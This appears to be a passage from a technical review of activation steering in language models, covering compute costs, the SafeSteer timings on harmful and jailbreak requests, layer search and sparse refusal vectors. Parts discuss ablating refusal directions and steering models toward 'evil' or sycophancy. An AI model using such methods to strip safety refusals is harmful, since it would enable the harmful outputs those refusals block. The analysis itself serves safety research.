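5. **Score coherence on the same answers as safety.** The same method in Qwen2.5-7B improved safety on plain harmful requests by 5 points, but MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% and the text became much less fluent. Yang and colleagues combine concept expression, relevance and fluency in a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so a model cannot make up for gibberish with a high score on the target behaviour.

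## What subspace steering costs

Steering takes resources at three stages: finding the subspace, tuning the intervention, and running it on every token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) makes a similar division and notes that fixed vectors add almost no overhead per token but need new preparation for each concept. The number of dimensions affects each stage differently.

### Running the intervention

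Projecting an activation of width d onto k directions takes kd multiplications to compute the inner products and another kd to rebuild the projected vector. With five directions and a width of 4,096, that is about 41,000 multiplications. Multiplying by a general d × d matrix takes d², or 16.8 million. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention.

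| Operation for one token | Multiplications | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Five directions at one layer | 41,000 | 0.0005% |
| Five directions at all 32 layers | 1.3 million | 0.016% |
| Full matrix at one layer | 16.8 million | 0.2% |
| Full matrix at all 32 layers | 537 million | 6.7% |

Using five directions instead of one makes no practical difference to the amount of computation. Even a full matrix takes little compute at a single layer, and some full matrices can be factored to take even less. AlphaSteer's matrix factors into rwᵀ, so computing w·h first and then scaling r by the result takes only 8,192 multiplications.

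Steering also needs little storage. At 16 bits per number, five directions take 41 kilobytes, a full matrix takes 34 megabytes, and the model takes 16 gigabytes. Writing the edit permanently into the weights removes the small amount of extra computation per token.

The delay that steering adds in practice depends on the software as well as the arithmetic. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports timings for a robot-control model of width 1,024, which took 127 milliseconds per call without steering. Adding a fixed vector at one layer made each call 31.5 milliseconds longer, and multiplying by a full matrix instead made it 30.9 milliseconds longer, about 24% in both cases. The paper attributes the delay to the hook, a piece of code that runs each time the model reaches the chosen layer.

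The hook ran ten times per call, so each run added about 3 milliseconds. That is long for a function call, and the hook may also have blocked some optimisation that speeds up the unsteered model.

Dimension does affect compute when a method works in a space larger than the activation. On Gemma 2 9B, HiDRA (Pham et al.) took 18% longer than an ordinary mean-based method when it mapped activations into 8,192 dimensions, and 31% longer with 16,384. Mapping an activation into 8,192 dimensions and back takes about 59 million multiplications at each steered layer, over a thousand times as many as projecting it onto five directions.

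### SafeSteer's timings

Zeng and colleagues timed SafeSteer on LLaVA-v1.5 against two other steering methods, ASTRA and SCANS, and against ETA, which evaluates the model's responses and tries to correct unsafe ones. The table gives the average number of seconds per response.

| Method | Harmless visual tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.71 | 4.26 |
| SafeSteer | 2.05 | 2.42 |
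| ASTRA | 2.52 | 6.05 |
| SCANS | 2.27 | 8.34 |
| ETA | 4.27 | 20.45 |

SafeSteer made responses 20% slower on harmless tasks and 43% faster on harmful requests. Steering only adds computation, so the speed-up probably comes from refusals being shorter than harmful answers. SafeSteer cut successful attacks on these 40 harmful requests from 18 to 3. If steering added 0.34 seconds, as it did on harmless tasks, the rest of the work took 2.08 seconds, about half the unsteered time, as expected if replies were half as long.

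However, this explanation remains a guess, because Zeng and colleagues do not report the length of the replies and more refusals do not always mean faster responses. ASTRA and SCANS at least halved the number of successful attacks on the same requests, yet their responses took longer than the unsteered model's.

Zeng and colleagues also describe SafeSteer as working in a single inference pass. This is true in the sense that the model writes only one response, but it has to do extra processing because the raw steering vector is the difference between activations with and without the safety prefix. If the prefix comes before the request, the model must reprocess the whole request, at least up to the steered layer. If it comes after, as their notation suggests, the model can reuse its stored computations and process only the prefix.

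This extra processing probably causes more of the delay than the five-dimensional projection, which SafeSteer computes only once per input. *SteerVLM* (2025), which uses a different method to steer a model from the same family, attributes its added delay mainly to an extra pass that records unsteered activations.

### Finding the subspace

Extracting a subspace takes little compute when it needs only recorded activations. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 pairs of 50-token prompts takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Decomposing the 200 activation differences adds a few billion operations at most. Singular value decomposition returns all the directions together, so extracting five takes no more compute than extracting one.

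Winninger compares the compute needed for his Recursive Feature Machine with that needed to train a refusal cone. For about n = 1,000 prompts and a width of d = 5,000, he estimates that the Recursive Feature Machine takes n²d = 5 × 10⁹ operations, mostly to compute the similarities between prompts. But finding the eigenvectors of a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix takes on the order of d³ = 1.25 × 10¹¹ operations, 25 times his estimate. Multiplying the activations by M takes about nd² = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations in each round, five times his estimate.

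The conclusion that the algorithm takes seconds still holds, because a laptop graphics card can perform trillions of operations per second. The larger omission is the computation needed to collect the activations. With 30 tokens per prompt, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ multiplications in an 8-billion-parameter model, far more than the algorithm itself, though the same card could still do it in well under a minute.

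Winninger estimates that training the refusal cone takes about 10¹⁸ operations. He multiplies 1,000 training steps by 64 examples, 1,000 tokens and 8 billion parameters to get 5 × 10¹⁷, then rounds up. At 30 trillion operations per second, that would take about nine hours, consistent with the "hours" he reports.

This estimate could be too low or too high. The formula leaves out the backward pass, which at least doubles the compute, and doesn't account for testing several directions at each step. But 1,000 tokens per example seems too many for short prompts and target replies. With 100 tokens, the product falls to 5 × 10¹⁶, still about 200 times the compute needed to collect activations for the Recursive Feature Machine.

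Training a cone takes more compute as dimensions are added, because training has to check every edge at each step, whereas a Recursive Feature Machine produces all its eigenvectors at once. Training a single direction can take little compute. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ operations for fine-tuning a rank-one edit for one concept, which is within a factor of three of the count for Winninger's activation collection.

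### Searching for the layer and strength

Tuning usually takes more compute than extraction because every test requires the model to write new responses. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat steering with a single direction as a search over layers and strengths. They studied 20 concepts, such as "evil", "sycophantic" and "maritime", in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each combination of layer and strength, the steered model answered 100 questions, and another model scored the answers for concept expression and coherence. The combination's utility is the average of the two scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

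Testing one combination of layer and strength on Llama 3.3 70B took about five and a half minutes on two graphics processors. Testing all 720 combinations of 80 layers and nine strengths for one concept would take 66 hours. Robertson and colleagues instead allowed 50 trials and used an optimiser that chooses each new combination based on the results so far.

To narrow the search, they calculate **prompt-boundary alignment** at each layer. They record the difference between paired activations at the last token of the prompt for 500 pairs, made from five pairs of instructions and 100 questions. The alignment is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

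A(ℓ) = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i < j

A layer is well aligned when different prompts give nearly the same direction. Searching only the 15 best-aligned layers reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best utility from 13.7 to 8.2. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

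Restricting the choice to a fixed band of middle layers might work as well as selecting layers by alignment. In Robertson and colleagues' tables of best settings, layers 28 to 42 contain the best layer for 19 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Similar bands of 15 consecutive layers contain it for 19 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 15 in Llama. Overall, the bands contain the best layer in 53 of 60 cases (88%), compared with 75% for the layers that alignment selects. Choosing the bands with hindsight overstates how well they would work in practice, but a fixed band would have been a useful baseline.

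They also define **concept granularity**, which measures how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another:

G(ℓ) = γ(ℓ)/A(ℓ)

Here γ is the average cosine similarity between differences from the same question. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, the granularity is 1.2. A granularity near 1 means the direction is about as consistent across questions as within one. Robertson and colleagues average the granularity over all layers.

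Concepts with higher granularity had lower best utility, with a correlation of −0.46. They also took more trials to tune, with a rank correlation of 0.37 in the main text and an ordinary correlation of 0.44 in the abstract. These relationships are moderate, so a developer can use granularity as a sign that a concept may be hard to steer, but not to predict reliably how hard.

### Failures of search and failures of one direction

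Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists even when steering appears to fail, and that researchers miss it because they test too few layers and strengths. Their results for Gemma 3 27B support this. After tuning, steering scored higher than the average of five prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts, although they chose the best settings using the same questions on which they report results.

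The results for Llama 3.3 70B are less encouraging, with a best utility of 59.9 for "evil" and 67.6 for "sycophantic". A model that ignored the concept but wrote perfectly coherent answers would score 50, so even a thorough search produced only weak steering towards "evil".

They also found that differences between questions account for 42% of the variation in direction, and concluded that "a single vector cannot represent a subspace". When they steered along the main direction in which the questions differed, utility fell by 18.8 points on average. But they had centred the data first, which removes the shared direction, as in the example where PCA missed refusal. They did not test whether adding more directions to the shared one would help.

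Their experiments show that a poor result at one layer and steering strength is weak evidence against a direction. This adds to the doubt about Winninger's choice of layers in the larger Qwen 3 models.

Steering with more dimensions could take much more compute to tune. With nine possible strengths for each direction, five directions have 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations at each layer. SafeSteer and Winninger avoid this by setting the relative strengths with a formula, which keeps the search small but may miss the best combination.

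Safety tests make each trial take longer. Trying Goyal and Daumé's 25 jailbreak texts with each of 100 harmful requests would produce 2,500 responses. Robertson and colleagues' Gemma tests took about four minutes per 100 responses. At that speed, generating the responses for one setting would take 100 minutes, not counting the time to judge them. A developer can save time by testing most settings on a small sample and running the full set only on the best ones.

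### Sparse vectors and low-dimensional subspaces

Some researchers make a steering vector smaller by setting most of its entries to zero. This makes the vector sparse, but sparsity is different from low dimension. The direction (½, ½, ½, ½) spans one dimension but has no zero entries, while the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are sparse but together span two dimensions. Rotating the axes can destroy sparsity but doesn't change the dimension of a subspace.

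Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, estimated how much a unit change in each entry of a refusal vector affects the model's next-token prediction, then zeroed the entries with the least effect. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their entries zeroed in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. One Llama vector kept only 9 of its 3,072 entries, and its success rate on StrongREJECT fell by about 5%.

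Dropping up to about 80% of the entries worked when the smallest were dropped first, and up to about 40% worked when they were chosen at random. Neither result requires refusal to have any special structure. If a vector's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 20% hold about 65% of its squared length, so keeping only those gives a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the original. Dropping a random 40% typically leaves a similarity of 0.77. The nine-entry vector is much harder to explain this way, unless those nine entries were unusually large.

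The same calculation casts doubt on a similar result for ablation. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, kept only the largest entries of the refusal direction when measuring how much of it an activation contained. In four models, 51–54% of the entries held 95% of the direction's squared length, and keeping only those preserved nearly all of the ablation's effect. But a vector with normally distributed entries would need about 55% of them to reach the same 95%, so these refusal directions are barely sparser than random ones. The ablation still changed every entry of the activation, because the method dropped the smaller entries only for the measurement.

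A rotation test was presented as evidence that the sparsity depends on the model's own axes. Masked ablation almost stopped working when the refusal direction was randomly rotated but the activations were not. However, a randomly rotated refusal direction is a random direction, so ablating it should have little effect even without a mask. A better test would rotate the activations too and check whether the same number of entries was still enough.

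Sparsity saves little memory or computation, since a full vector of 3,072 entries takes up only 6 kilobytes and adding it requires very few operations. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which steers only selected entries, reports slightly faster inference than other steering methods, but choosing those entries beforehand takes about 15 minutes.
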